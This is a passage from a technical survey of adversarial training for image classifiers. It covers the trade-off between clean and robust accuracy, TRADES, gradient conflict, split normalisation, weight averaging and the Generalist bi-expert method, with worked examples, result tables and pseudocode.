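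| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |

As λ decreases, each point of clean accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of robust accuracy. The loss is about 0.7 points between λ = 5 and λ = 2, 2.5 points between λ = 2 and λ = 0.4, and 4.4 points between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.1.

The trade-off curve has much the same shape under AutoAttack. Wang and Wang report 83.91% clean and 48.20% robust accuracy at λ = 6, and 87.88% and 40.32% at λ = 1, a loss of about 2 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained. When they pushed TRADES further, to 89.91% clean accuracy, its robust accuracy was only 30.20% under APGD, the version of PGD that shrinks its own steps. AutoAttack includes APGD, so robust accuracy under AutoAttack would be no higher. The last two points of clean accuracy therefore reduced robust accuracy by at least ten points.

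TRADES improves on the β-weighted loss mainly at settings that favor robustness. At λ = 6, it has 3.8 points more robust accuracy than standard adversarial training and only 0.4 points less clean accuracy. At λ = 1, its result is almost identical to the half-and-half result. Zhang and colleagues recommend λ between 1 and 10, which on this network gives a clean accuracy of roughly 88% or less. Comparing TRADES with a method that has 89% or 90% clean accuracy therefore tests TRADES where it is weakest.

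### Opposed gradients

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. In joint training each loss has its own gradient, and the step follows their weighted average. Take a network with just two weights, a and b, and suppose that:

clean loss = (a − 2)² + (b − 2)²

adversarial loss = (a − 2)² + (b + 1)²

Both losses are lowest at a = 2, but the clean loss is lowest at b = 2 and the adversarial loss at b = −1. If training starts at a = 1 and b = 0, the clean loss is 5 and the adversarial loss is 2. The clean gradient is (−2, −4) and the adversarial gradient is (−2, 2). Gradients are usually said to conflict when their dot product is negative, and here it is (−2)(−2) + (−4)(2) = −4. Subtracting 0.1 times the clean gradient moves the parameters to (1.2, 0.4), which lowers the clean loss to 3.20 but raises the adversarial loss to 2.60. Subtracting 0.1 times the adversarial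 gradient instead moves them to (1.2, −0.2), which lowers the adversarial loss to 1.28 but raises the clean loss to 5.48.

A descent step using the average of the two gradients, (−2, −1), still lowers both losses, to 4.25 and 1.85, so the conflict slows joint training here but does not stop it. Training converges to a = 2 and b = 2 − 3β, where the clean loss is 9β² and the adversarial loss is 9(1 − β)². There the weighted gradients cancel, and any small change in b would lower one loss and raise the other. The result is on the frontier for this network, and changing β only moves it along that frontier.

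When joint training of any network settles, the weighted gradients of the two losses must cancel, so they are either both zero or exactly opposed. Opposed gradients therefore appear at the best possible compromise as well as at a poor one, and measuring them does not show which of the two training has reached.

In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the conflict between the clean and adversarial gradients does lead joint training to poor compromises. They measure this conflict by μ, the product of the two gradients' lengths and one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For a small attack, the adversarial gradient is roughly the clean gradient plus a correction proportional to the attack, so μ can grow no faster than the square of the attack budget. They checked this with a linear classifier of handwritten ones and twos, for which the worst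 attack has an exact formula. As the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew almost quadratically and both clean and robust accuracy fell. They also found conflict in ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, μ is above zero whenever the two gradients point in different directions, even if a step against either would lower both losses, so a large μ doesn't necessarily mean that they oppose each other.

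Xue and colleagues set a target for the cosine, such as 0.8. If the cosine between the two gradients is below the target, their method adds just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to bring the sum's cosine with the clean gradient up to the target. If it is above the target, the method uses the clean gradient alone. They say that this keeps training moving where a plain average would cancel to zero, but their formula also gives zero when the gradients are exactly opposed.

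With the angle corrected, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.39% to 86.59%, and its accuracy under PGD rose from 47.03% to 74.42%. But accuracy under PGD was still 70.33% at a budget of 32/255, four times the one used in training, which suggests that the attack was failing rather than that the network was robust. Under AutoAttack, the same network's accuracy was 35.17%. Wang and Wang's half-and-half network, also a ResNet-18, had higher accuracy both on clean images (87.84%) and under AutoAttack (40.06%). The two groups trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that correcting the angle improves the trade-off.

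Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, studied the conflict between an invariance loss and the clean and adversarial classification losses. The invariance loss penalises any difference between the network's internal representations of an image and of the attacked copy, as the second term of TRADES does for the network's outputs. Its gradient had a cosine close to zero with the gradient of the two classification losses, and the two gradients had opposite signs in over 40% of the parameters. Unrelated gradients would have opposite signs in about half of them, so these two seem closer to unrelated than opposed.

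Waseda and colleagues found strong opposition in one half of the invariance loss. Training can reduce that loss by moving the attacked image's representation towards the clean one, or by moving the clean one towards the attacked one, which damages a good representation to match a bad one. They blocked the second route with a stop-gradient, which treats the clean representation as fixed. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the average cosine from 0.06 to 0.68, but clean accuracy fell from 82.93% to 82.47% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.50% to 45.21%. Removing the conflict helped only when they also changed the network's normalisation.

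### Shared normalisation statistics

Most of these networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep signals in a steady range. During training, each layer subtracts the batch's mean from each signal, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It also keeps running averages of the mean and standard deviation for use at test time.

Joint training passes both clean and attacked images through these layers. Suppose a signal has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. After normalisation, the clean signals have a mean of −0.71 and the attacked ones a mean of +0.71, each with a standard deviation of 0.71. Neither group has the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the layer is meant to produce.

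*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the statistics of one layer in a 26-layer ResNet differed between ordinary and adversarial training. It describes an earlier remedy by Xie and Yuille, who gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images. At test time, however, somebody must choose a set without knowing whether the image has been attacked. The 2022 paper proposes removing the layers altogether, but this appears to do less well under stronger attacks. Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, note that AutoAttack lowers the robust accuracy of the resulting networks.

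Waseda and colleagues avoided the choice by using both sets in training and only the attacked set for every test image. In the ResNet-18 experiment above, this change alone raised clean accuracy from 82.93% to 84.35% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.50% to 47.96%. Adding the stop-gradient raised these to 85.51% and 49.30%. In the larger WideResNet-34-10, the same change alone raised AutoAttack accuracy from 41.17% to 47.31% and clean accuracy by about one point.

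They then took a network trained with their full method and switched it to the clean set at test time, leaving every other weight the same. Clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. Changing a small part of the network can evidently move it from one end of the trade-off almost to the other.

The same two changes also raised the clean accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 from 81.25% to 85.62%, while AutoAttack accuracy hardly changed, from 48.54% to 48.58%. Clean accuracy was 82.13% with only the split and 80.90% with only the stop-gradient, so most of the gain came from combining them.

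### One set of training settings for two tasks

A joint loss also forces both tasks to share an optimiser, a learning rate and a weight decay (the rate at which training shrinks the weights). Wang and Wang tested whether the tasks suit different settings, mostly by training separate experts and averaging their weights. They compared SGD, which applies one learning rate to every weight, with Adam, which adapts the rate for each weight. Networks that used Adam to learn from attacked images had clearly lower robust accuracy than those that used SGD. Using Adam only for the clean images avoided this drop.

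Their evidence on learning rates is more mixed. With the clean expert's rate at 0.1, lowering the robust expert's rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raised AutoAttack accuracy by 4.5 points and reduced clean accuracy by one point. But the most robust of the five combinations they report, at 48.03%, used 0.01 for both experts, and a jointly trained network could also use a single rate of 0.01. Some of the benefit of separate rates may just be clean accuracy traded for robustness.

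### Easier attacks and blended images

Two older remedies keep one network and change the images it learns from. Friendly adversarial training (FAT), from 2020, weakens the attack by stopping PGD soon after the network starts to misclassify the image, so the training image is only slightly past the decision boundary. (FAT also stands for fast adversarial training, the family of one-step methods that Teymourian and colleagues work on.) Interpolated adversarial training (IAT), from 2019, blends pairs of images and their labels, so a mixture of 70% cat and 30% lorry gets a label in the same proportions. IAT trains on blends of clean images and on blends of attacked images, which encourages the network's output to change gradually between examples.

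Wang and Wang ran both as baselines. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (β = 1) | 84.32 / 44.37 | 87.32 / 46.11 | 60.10 / 23.87 |
| Half-and-half loss (β = ½) | 87.84 / 40.06 | 89.27 / 44.81 | 60.84 / 19.17 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 83.91 / 48.20 | 85.11 / 52.19 | 59.93 / 23.72 |
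| TRADES, λ = 1 | 87.88 / 40.32 | 87.20 / 49.81 | 60.18 / 23.22 |
| FAT | 87.72 / 43.14 | 89.65 / 44.73 | 61.71 / 20.01 |
| IAT | 84.60 / 35.13 | 87.93 / 43.80 | 57.04 / 15.50 |

With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, FAT matches the clean accuracy of the half-and-half loss and is about three points more robust. This fits the earlier finding that full-strength attacks on boundary samples lower clean accuracy and add almost no robustness. FAT's advantage is almost zero in the larger network and less than a point on each measure on CIFAR-100. IAT does worse than the half-and-half loss on both measures in all three settings. Differences of a point or so mean little, because Wang and Wang ran these methods as competitors to their own and picked each network's best checkpoint using the test images.

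### Separate classes for attacked images

Levi and Kontorovich changed the labels instead. Their method, double boundary adversarial training (DBAT), puts the attacked images of each class in a separate class, so CIFAR-10 has 20 classes instead of ten. The network learns to label a clean image of a cat "cat" and an attacked one "attacked cat". At test time, each original class's score is the higher of its two probabilities, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. Labeling an attacked cat "attacked cat" therefore counts as correct.

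Splitting each class into clean and attacked images may make the boundaries easier to learn. A single boundary around all cats, clean and attacked, may have to be very convoluted, while separate boundaries around the two groups can each be simple and so take fewer examples to learn. Levi and Kontorovich support this with a calculation for idealised classifiers, in which simpler boundaries save more examples than the doubled number of classes adds. They call it a plausibility argument because it assumes that the attacker chooses the changes before seeing the data. Doubling the classes enlarges only the last layer of the network, which for CIFAR-100 adds about 0.13% to the number of weights.

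On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, DBAT reached 95.01% clean accuracy, against 95.43% for ordinary training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.08%, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, which had 84.92% clean accuracy. Giving the attacked classes eight times the weight lowered DBAT's clean accuracy to 92.56% and raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 45.91%, but with weights above ten, training began to break down. On CIFAR-100, DBAT had 75.18% clean and 18.17% robust accuracy, against 58.24% and 24.90% for TRADES. DBAT can therefore reach levels of clean accuracy that TRADES cannot reach without losing nearly all its robustness, but it does not match TRADES where robustness matters most.

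Two details make the comparison less favourable to DBAT. First, it used weight averaging and a form of data augmentation that blanks out a patch of each image, which together account for 2.21 points of its clean accuracy and 3.55 points of its robust accuracy. Second, its robustness depends heavily on the attack. Its accuracy under PGD was 54.61%, about the same as for standard adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it fell by 14.5 points, compared with only about 3 for standard training. The resulting 40.08% is the right figure to compare, because it is for an attacker who knows how the network merges its paired classes, and the merging rule is part of the classifier. Accuracy was 50.31% against an attacker who ignores the merging.

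### Later methods with one network

The full method of Waseda and colleagues combines the stop-gradient and the split normalisation with a small network, used only in training, that predicts the clean representation from the attacked one. It also rebalances the clean and adversarial losses after every epoch, giving more weight to the adversarial loss as clean accuracy improves. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 87.82% clean and 49.02% AutoAttack accuracy. In Wang and Wang's tests, TRADES at λ = 1 had the same clean accuracy but was almost nine points less robust. Even allowing for different training set-ups, that gap is large enough to show that one network can do better than the TRADES frontier.

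Another approach is to let adversarial training change only part of the network. Wang and colleagues' sparse fine-tuning paper found the 5% of weights that receive most of the adversarial gradient. They then trained only those weights in a pretrained network. In one large image model, this method updated 3.6% of the parameters and was more accurate than full adversarial training under all four attacks they tried. It also beat LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices, by 3.04 points of clean accuracy and 2.83 points of accuracy under PGD. They still describe the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as persistent.

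Waseda and colleagues also tested whether two networks do better than one shared network. In LBGAT, an ordinary network trains on clean images while the robust network learns to match its outputs. LBGAT reached 85.50% clean and 49.26% AutoAttack accuracy. TRADES with the stop-gradient and split normalisation uses only one network and reached almost the same accuracies, 85.62% and 48.58%. Waseda and colleagues then varied how many layers the clean and attacked images shared. With ordinary normalisation, robustness was poor when the images shared every layer and better when each type had its own network. With split normalisation and the stop-gradient, sharing layers improved the results. In these experiments, the benefit of a separate clean network seems to have come largely from keeping its statistics and gradients separate, which a single network can also do.

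## Averaging the weights of neural networks

Bi-expert training produces two separately trained networks and then averages them into one. Each weight of the new network is a weighted mean of the two weights in the same position. The average of two accurate networks is often no better than guessing, and averaging works only when the two are related in particular ways.

### Hidden units have no fixed order

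The main obstacle is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ might have two hidden units, which compute max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), and output the first minus the second. Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function. But if the original and swapped weights are averaged, both hidden units respond to (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the output weights of +1 and −1 average to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

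Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) give the general rule in *Git Re-Basin*. Let W and b be the weights and offsets that feed a layer, V the weights that lead out of it, and P a matrix that reorders its units. Replacing W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ leaves the network's function unchanged. Each hidden layer can be reordered separately, so the number of orderings for the whole network is the product of the numbers for each layer. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, they count about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. Each training run ends in one of these orderings by chance, so two independent runs will almost never end in the same one.

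Researchers measure the damage along the straight line between two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The loss barrier, in the form that Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, use, is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the matching mean of the losses at its ends:

barrier = max over λ of { L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − [(1 − λ)L(θ₁) + λL(θ₂)] }, for λ between 0 and 1

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, and any weighted average of them should do about as well as they do.

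### What a shared start changes

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how much two training runs can differ before averaging their weights fails. They trained two copies of a network from the same random starting weights, varying only the order of the images and their random alterations. Even so, for every network except the smallest, averaging the trained copies' weights gave a network that did no better than random guessing.

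Frankle and colleagues then trained a single network for a while before copying it. Copies made late enough were linearly connected, which by their definition means that error rose by less than 2 points along the line between the copies' weights. On CIFAR-10, this took 3% of the training run for a 20-layer ResNet and 1.5% for VGG-16, an older design without shortcut connections. ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed 20%. Late copies also have less time to drift apart, so the group repeated the CIFAR-10 test and trained every copy for the full length, however late the split. The results were indistinguishable, so the shared early training explains the connection.

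The other way to connect two networks is to reorder the units of one after training to match the other. Ainsworth and colleagues did this by comparing weights or activations layer by layer, which takes seconds to minutes. They reduced the loss barrier to zero between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, though the networks were wide and did not use batch normalisation. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still names shared early training and reordering as the two usual ways to get a straight line of low loss between networks. Curved paths of low loss connect even unrelated networks, but they do not ensure that the average has low loss, because it lies on the straight line.

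### Why normalisation statistics need recomputing

Even after reordering, the signals inside an averaged network shrink. Jordan and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. In two aligned networks, the signals of matching units typically have a correlation of about 0.4, since the units have learned similar but not identical features. If each signal has variance v, their mean has variance (½ + ½ × 0.4)v = 0.7v. The first layer therefore loses 30% of its variance, and the loss seems to compound with depth. By the last layers of a VGG network and a ResNet-50, the variance had fallen more than tenfold, and the units' outputs barely depended on the image.

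Batch-normalisation layers do not correct this shrinkage by themselves. At test time they divide each signal by a stored standard deviation, and the average of two networks' stored values fits the signals in those networks, not the weaker signal in the averaged one. In the example above, the averaged signal has a standard deviation of only √0.7, or 0.84, times the stored one, so it leaves the layer 16% too weak. Passing training images through the averaged network and recording new means and standard deviations corrects this without changing any weight. The correction used by Jordan's group also works for other networks. It rescales each unit so that its statistics match the average of its parents'. An earlier alignment method had left a barrier of 16 points of accuracy between two ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, while alignment with rescaling left 1.5 points. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, rescaling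 cut the barrier from 76 points to 20.

Anyone averaging a clean expert with a robust one also has to decide whether to recompute the normalisation statistics on clean images, attacked images or both. The choice could matter a good deal, since Waseda's group moved a network almost from one end of the trade-off to the other by changing only its normalisation layers.

### Averaging along one training run

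Successive weights from a single run share nearly all their history, so a barrier between them is unlikely. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes snapshots at intervals late in training and gives each the same share. An exponential moving average (EMA) changes after every update:

average ← d × average + (1 − d) × current weights

Each update uses a small batch of images, so the weights keep jumping around near a low point of the loss. Averaging reduces this movement. For example, if the loss is w² and w alternates between −1 and 1, every snapshot has a loss of 1, but the average weight, 0, has a loss of 0. In an exponential moving average with the common decay rate d = 0.999, the weights from the latest 1,000 updates make up 63% of the average. At 128 images per batch, 1,000 updates cover about two and a half passes through CIFAR-10. Averaging requires storing a second copy of the weights,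 but it doesn't require computing extra gradients.

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) gives results for plain adversarial training with and without an EMA. Most are for PreActResNet-18, a ResNet-18 that applies normalisation before each layer's weights instead of after. Tiny-ImageNet has 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. Each cell gives the percentage clean accuracy, then the percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images, and the final checkpoint is from after 200 epochs.

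| Data and network | Plain, best | EMA, best | Plain, final | EMA, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 81.61 / 47.51 | 83.50 / 49.89 | 84.67 / 42.31 | 84.94 / 43.83 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.38 / 51.94 | 87.66 / 52.65 | 87.04 / 45.87 | 87.12 / 46.34 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 55.94 / 24.84 | 57.26 / 25.83 | 56.39 / 19.80 | 58.40 / 20.51 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 45.29 / 17.29 | 49.56 / 19.47 | 48.70 / 14.19 | 49.35 / 15.56 |

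Averaging the weights raises both clean and robust accuracy in all eight comparisons. In the first row, the best checkpoint gains 1.89 points on clean images and 2.38 under attack, with a single network and loss and no separate expert for clean images. Some of the apparent trade-off in plain adversarial training therefore comes from noise in the final weights.

The EMA does not prevent robust overfitting. In the first row, its AutoAttack accuracy falls by about 6 points between the best checkpoint and the end, slightly more than without averaging. An average that reaches back only a few epochs will decline along with the weights it tracks. The researchers attribute the overfitting to the cut in the learning rate, which they say lets the network memorise fragile patterns in the attacked training images. When they halved the rate instead of dividing it by ten, the averaged network declined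 only slightly and its peak was higher. Their full method, ReBAT, adds a loss term that pulls the current network's predictions towards those of the averaged one. It finished at 81.91% clean and 51.22% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with almost no decline, making it more robust than the plain EMA but 1.6 points less accurate on clean images.

In their paper on Robust Alignment, Wang and colleagues compare the EMA's 83.50% clean and 49.89% AutoAttack accuracy with the scores of 11 newer methods, including their own. None of the 11 does better on both measures. Their own method scores 82.76% and 51.65%. The closest rival on clean images, KD+SWA, combines weight averaging with distillation (training a network to match another's outputs) and scores 84.06% and 49.82%. The scores come from several papers with different set-ups, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. But an averaged network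 is clearly a much stronger baseline than plain adversarial training. It is also a fairer baseline for bi-expert training, because Wang and Wang build their global model with an EMA too.

### Averaging fine-tuned copies

A model soup is an average of several networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, which give them the shared start that Frankle's group found necessary. The networks are fine-tuned on the same task with different learning rates, optimisers or random seeds. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) object that a soup can require dozens of fine-tuned models. They instead fine-tune once, split the resulting change in each layer into strong and weak directions, and reweight those directions. They say this retains much of the benefit of a soup. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports mixed results from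 averaging fine-tuned models that differ in a single setting.

The models in a soup are all trained for the same goal, unlike a clean expert and a robust one. A closer precedent is WiSE-FT, which averages a fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it came from. It is meant to keep accuracy high on photographs unlike those used for fine-tuning, not to resist attacks. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) tested this with equal weight on each model, using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. On DomainNet, where CLIP already did well before fine-tuning, averaging improved every method tested. On iWildCam, where CLIP did poorly before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models did better without averaging. A model that is bad at a task has little to contribute to the average, which is a concern for clean experts because their accuracy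 under attack is close to zero.

### Barriers between ordinary and robust networks

*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) examines paths between VGG networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, some of them adversarially. The researchers joined each pair of networks by a curve, which they trained to keep the clean loss low. They then attacked nine networks along each curve with 10 steps of PGD at 8/255.

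The loss on clean images had no barrier along any of these curves. The loss on attacked images peaked between the two ends, both when an ordinary network was joined to a robust one and when two robust networks were joined. Between two robust networks, the networks along the curve did about as well on clean images as the two at the ends but were less robust than either. An averaged network can therefore do well in ordinary tests and still have lost much of its robustness.

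The researchers next trained the curves on attacked images. This removed the hill between two robust networks, but a hill remained between an ordinary network and a robust one. Even a curve trained to avoid that hill did not, so the plain average of two such networks is unlikely to be robust. But these networks were trained independently, and the result may not carry over to experts that share much of their training. In Generalist, redistribution repeatedly gives both experts a common starting point.

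### Robust Critical Fine-Tuning

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, kept the two networks close together by making one from the other. Their method, RiFT, starts from an adversarially trained network and has three steps:

1. Find the layer that matters least for robustness. For each layer, the program looks for the change in its weights that most increases the loss on attacked training images. The change may be at most 10% as long as the layer's weight vector. The layer with the smallest increase is the least critical.
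2. Freeze all the other layers and fine-tune this one on clean images for 10 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001 that drops halfway through.
3. Average the two networks as (1 − α) × robust weights + α × fine-tuned weights. Choose the α that most improves clean accuracy while robust accuracy stays no more than 0.1 points below its original value.

Only one layer differs between the two networks, so the average changes only that layer. The best α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

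The layers of a network differed greatly in how much changing them could reduce robustness. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer in the second of the network's four stages added 0.09 to the loss and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to a layer in the last stage added 12.94 to the loss and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, nearly all of it. The table gives accuracies before and after RiFT, in per cent, with robust accuracy measured by 10-step PGD at 8/255.

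| Data and network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.46 | 83.44 | 53.63 | 53.65 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.41 | 87.89 | 55.40 | 55.41 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 57.10 | 58.74 | 30.15 | 30.17 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 62.35 | 64.56 | 31.66 | 31.64 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 49.10 | 50.61 | 23.28 | 23.34 |
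| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.78 | 55.31 | 26.07 | 26.17 |

Clean accuracy rises by 0.5 to 2.5 points, and robust accuracy barely changes, partly because the third step rejects any average that lowers it by more than 0.1 points. Zhu and colleagues picked the starting and fine-tuned checkpoints by their accuracy on test images. They did not run AutoAttack, which might reveal losses that 10 steps of PGD miss.

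Fine-tuning only the least critical layer helped preserve robustness. Fine-tuning every layer of the ResNet-18 gave 83.56% clean and 52.66% robust accuracy, while fine-tuning the one layer gave robust accuracy about a percentage point higher and almost the same clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the two least critical layers instead of one lowered robust accuracy to 52.47%. The search tests each layer with the others held fixed, and changing two layers together may do harm even if changing either one alone does not.

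As α rose from zero, both accuracies improved at first, with robust accuracy gaining about 0.3 points. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim by Tsipras's group that accurate and robust classifiers rely on fundamentally different features. It seems safer to conclude only that the network was not yet on its trade-off frontier, since a small change could raise both accuracies. The theorem by Tsipras's group concerns classifiers that are already on that frontier.

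RiFT's gains are also small compared with the gap they are meant to close. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-34-10 reaches about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly 8 points more than the robust one, and RiFT recovers half a point of that difference. On networks already trained with TRADES, it added only about a third of a point. The EMA improved clean accuracy by about as much as RiFT did on a very similar 18-layer network, and it also raised robust accuracy.

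### Merging clean and robust vision-language models

Recent work on merging has moved to vision-language models such as CLIP, which link images with text. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on clean images and another on attacked ones, so the two share a start. The change that fine-tuning makes to the weights is called a task vector. If θ₀ is the pretrained model and c and r are the clean and robust task vectors, then adding them in shares of 1 − γ and γ gives

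θ₀ + (1 − γ)c + γr = (1 − γ)(θ₀ + c) + γ(θ₀ + r)

which is simply the weighted average of the two fine-tuned models, with γ as the mixing ratio.

Merging is attractive because changing γ requires no retraining, whereas joint training needs a new run for every balance between the losses. But Dong, Qu and colleagues (*Tug-of-War No More*, 2026) found that simple merging produces a nearly linear trade-off, in which each gain in clean or robust accuracy brings a roughly proportional drop in the other. They attribute this to merging every weight in the same proportion, whether it helps both goals or puts them in conflict.

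A problem with two weights, a and b, shows how much equal shares can lose:

clean loss = 9a² + b²

adversarial loss = (a − 1)² + 9(b − 1)²

The clean expert settles at (0, 0) and the robust expert at (1, 1), and each has a loss of 10 on the other's task. Their equal average, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 2.5 on both tasks. The clean loss depends mostly on a and the adversarial loss mostly on b, so an average that gives the robust expert a weight of 10% for a and 90% for b does better. It lands at (0.1, 0.9), where both losses are 0.9. Joint training with equal weights on the two losses finds the same point. The plain average of the experts therefore does worse than the joint training it is supposed to improve on, even though there is no barrier between the experts.

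*Tug-of-War No More* uses masks to treat weights differently. It refines the masks along the path that the weights follow during adversarial training, and gives each step an importance that depends on how sensitive the model's predictions are there. Dong's group proved that, to a first approximation, the masks reduce interference between clean accuracy and robustness, and reported consistently better trade-offs than earlier methods.

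*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) takes the change in weights that adversarial training produces in one model, adjusts its overall size, and adds it to other models that have had no adversarial training. The models are robot policies that turn images and instructions into actions, each specialised for its own task.

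## How bi-expert training works

Generalist trains a clean expert and a robust expert separately and averages their weights after every update. Late in training, it also copies the averaged weights back into both. Wang and Wang call this a bi-expert framework. The methods that merge vision-language models also train a clean copy and a robust copy separately, but average them only once, at the end. Generalist keeps three sets of weights for one network design: θn for the clean expert, θr for the robust expert and θg for the global model. The experts learn from images, while the global model changes only through averaging and is the only network kept after training.

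### One update

Both experts work on the same minibatch. The clean expert takes an ordinary training step on the images as they are. A 10-step PGD attack then alters a copy of each image to raise the robust expert's loss, and the robust expert takes a step on the altered copies. Finally, the global model moves a thousandth of the way towards a weighted mean of the two experts. In pseudocode, with the preferred settings:

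```
start with weights θn, θr and θg for the same network design
for each minibatch of images x with labels y:
    θn ← clean expert's optimiser step on loss(θn, x, y)
    x′ ← 10-step PGD on x, attacking θr
    θr ← robust expert's optimiser step on loss(θr, x′, y)
    θg ← 0.999 θg + 0.001 [γ θr + (1 − γ) θn]
    at the end of every 5th epoch, from epoch 75 onwards:
        θn ← θg
        θr ← θg
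return θg
```

The algorithm printed in the paper differs from this description in two places, and neither works if taken literally. First, it gives the interval between copies in minibatches, while the text gives it in epochs. With both experts reset every five minibatches, the global model would move only about 0.3% as far between resets as an expert does, and learning would almost stop. Second, the printed attack puts the current image inside the sign function, although the paper's formula for adversarial training has the standard PGD step.

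For example, suppose one weight is 0.50 in the global model, 0.80 in the robust expert and 0.20 in the clean expert, and the mixing ratio γ is 0.75. The experts' weighted mean is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65. The new global weight is 0.999 × 0.50 + 0.001 × 0.65 = 0.50015. If the experts' weights then stopped changing, the global weight would take 693 updates to move halfway to 0.65.

An update made k steps ago has a weight of 0.001 × 0.999ᵏ in the current average. With 128 images per batch, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 updates, which replace 32% of the average. Five epochs replace 86% and ten replace 98%. Apart from what the copying passes on, the global model therefore mostly reflects the last few epochs.

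### Separate settings for each expert

Wang and Wang (2023), in *Appendix of Generalist*, list these settings for CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Clean expert | Robust expert |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Unmodified | Attacked by 10 steps of PGD, with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |
| Initial learning rate, ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Initial learning rate, WideResNet-32-10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
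| Weight decay, ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | 0.0035 |
| Weight decay, WideResNet-32-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |

Training lasts 120 epochs and uses SGD with a momentum of 0.9. The robust expert's learning rate stays constant until epoch 40. It then appears to fall linearly to a tenth of its initial value at epoch 60, and linearly again to a hundredth at epoch 120. For the ResNet-18, the two experts' initial learning rates differ by a factor of ten and their weight decays by a factor of seven.

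Each expert can also have its own data augmentation, label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain labels) or weight averaging. Wang and Wang used the plain cross-entropy loss for both experts, although the framework would allow a TRADES loss for the robust one.

The appendix lists 200 epochs for CIFAR-100. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), who extend the method in *Generalist++*, list 120 epochs and report the same ResNet-18 accuracies. On ImageNet, they reduce the attack to 3 steps and the budget to 4/255, and double the number of epochs.

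### What redistribution does

For the first 75 epochs, the experts train without receiving weights from the global model. Wang and Wang reason that averaging poorly trained experts would give a misleading global model, and that copying it back would compound the error. From epoch 75, redistribution copies the global model's weights to both experts every c epochs, with c = 5 preferred. Wang, Mo and colleagues say this stops the experts from drifting too far from their shared target. It also gives the experts a recent common starting point, which is usually what makes weight averaging work.

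Redistribution also slows learning, because the global model trails behind the experts and each copy moves them back to its position. If both experts moved steadily in the same direction after a copy, with 128 images per batch, the global model would cover 56% of their distance in five epochs, and they would lose the other 44% at the next copy. The global model would cover only 17% if copies came every epoch, and 83% if they came every 15 epochs. These figures are rough because real training paths are neither straight nor steady, but they fit the 2025 paper's explanation that copying every epoch leaves the experts too little time to adapt to their own tasks. If copies are too rare, the experts may move so far apart that their average performs well on neither task.

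### A schedule that ends with the clean expert

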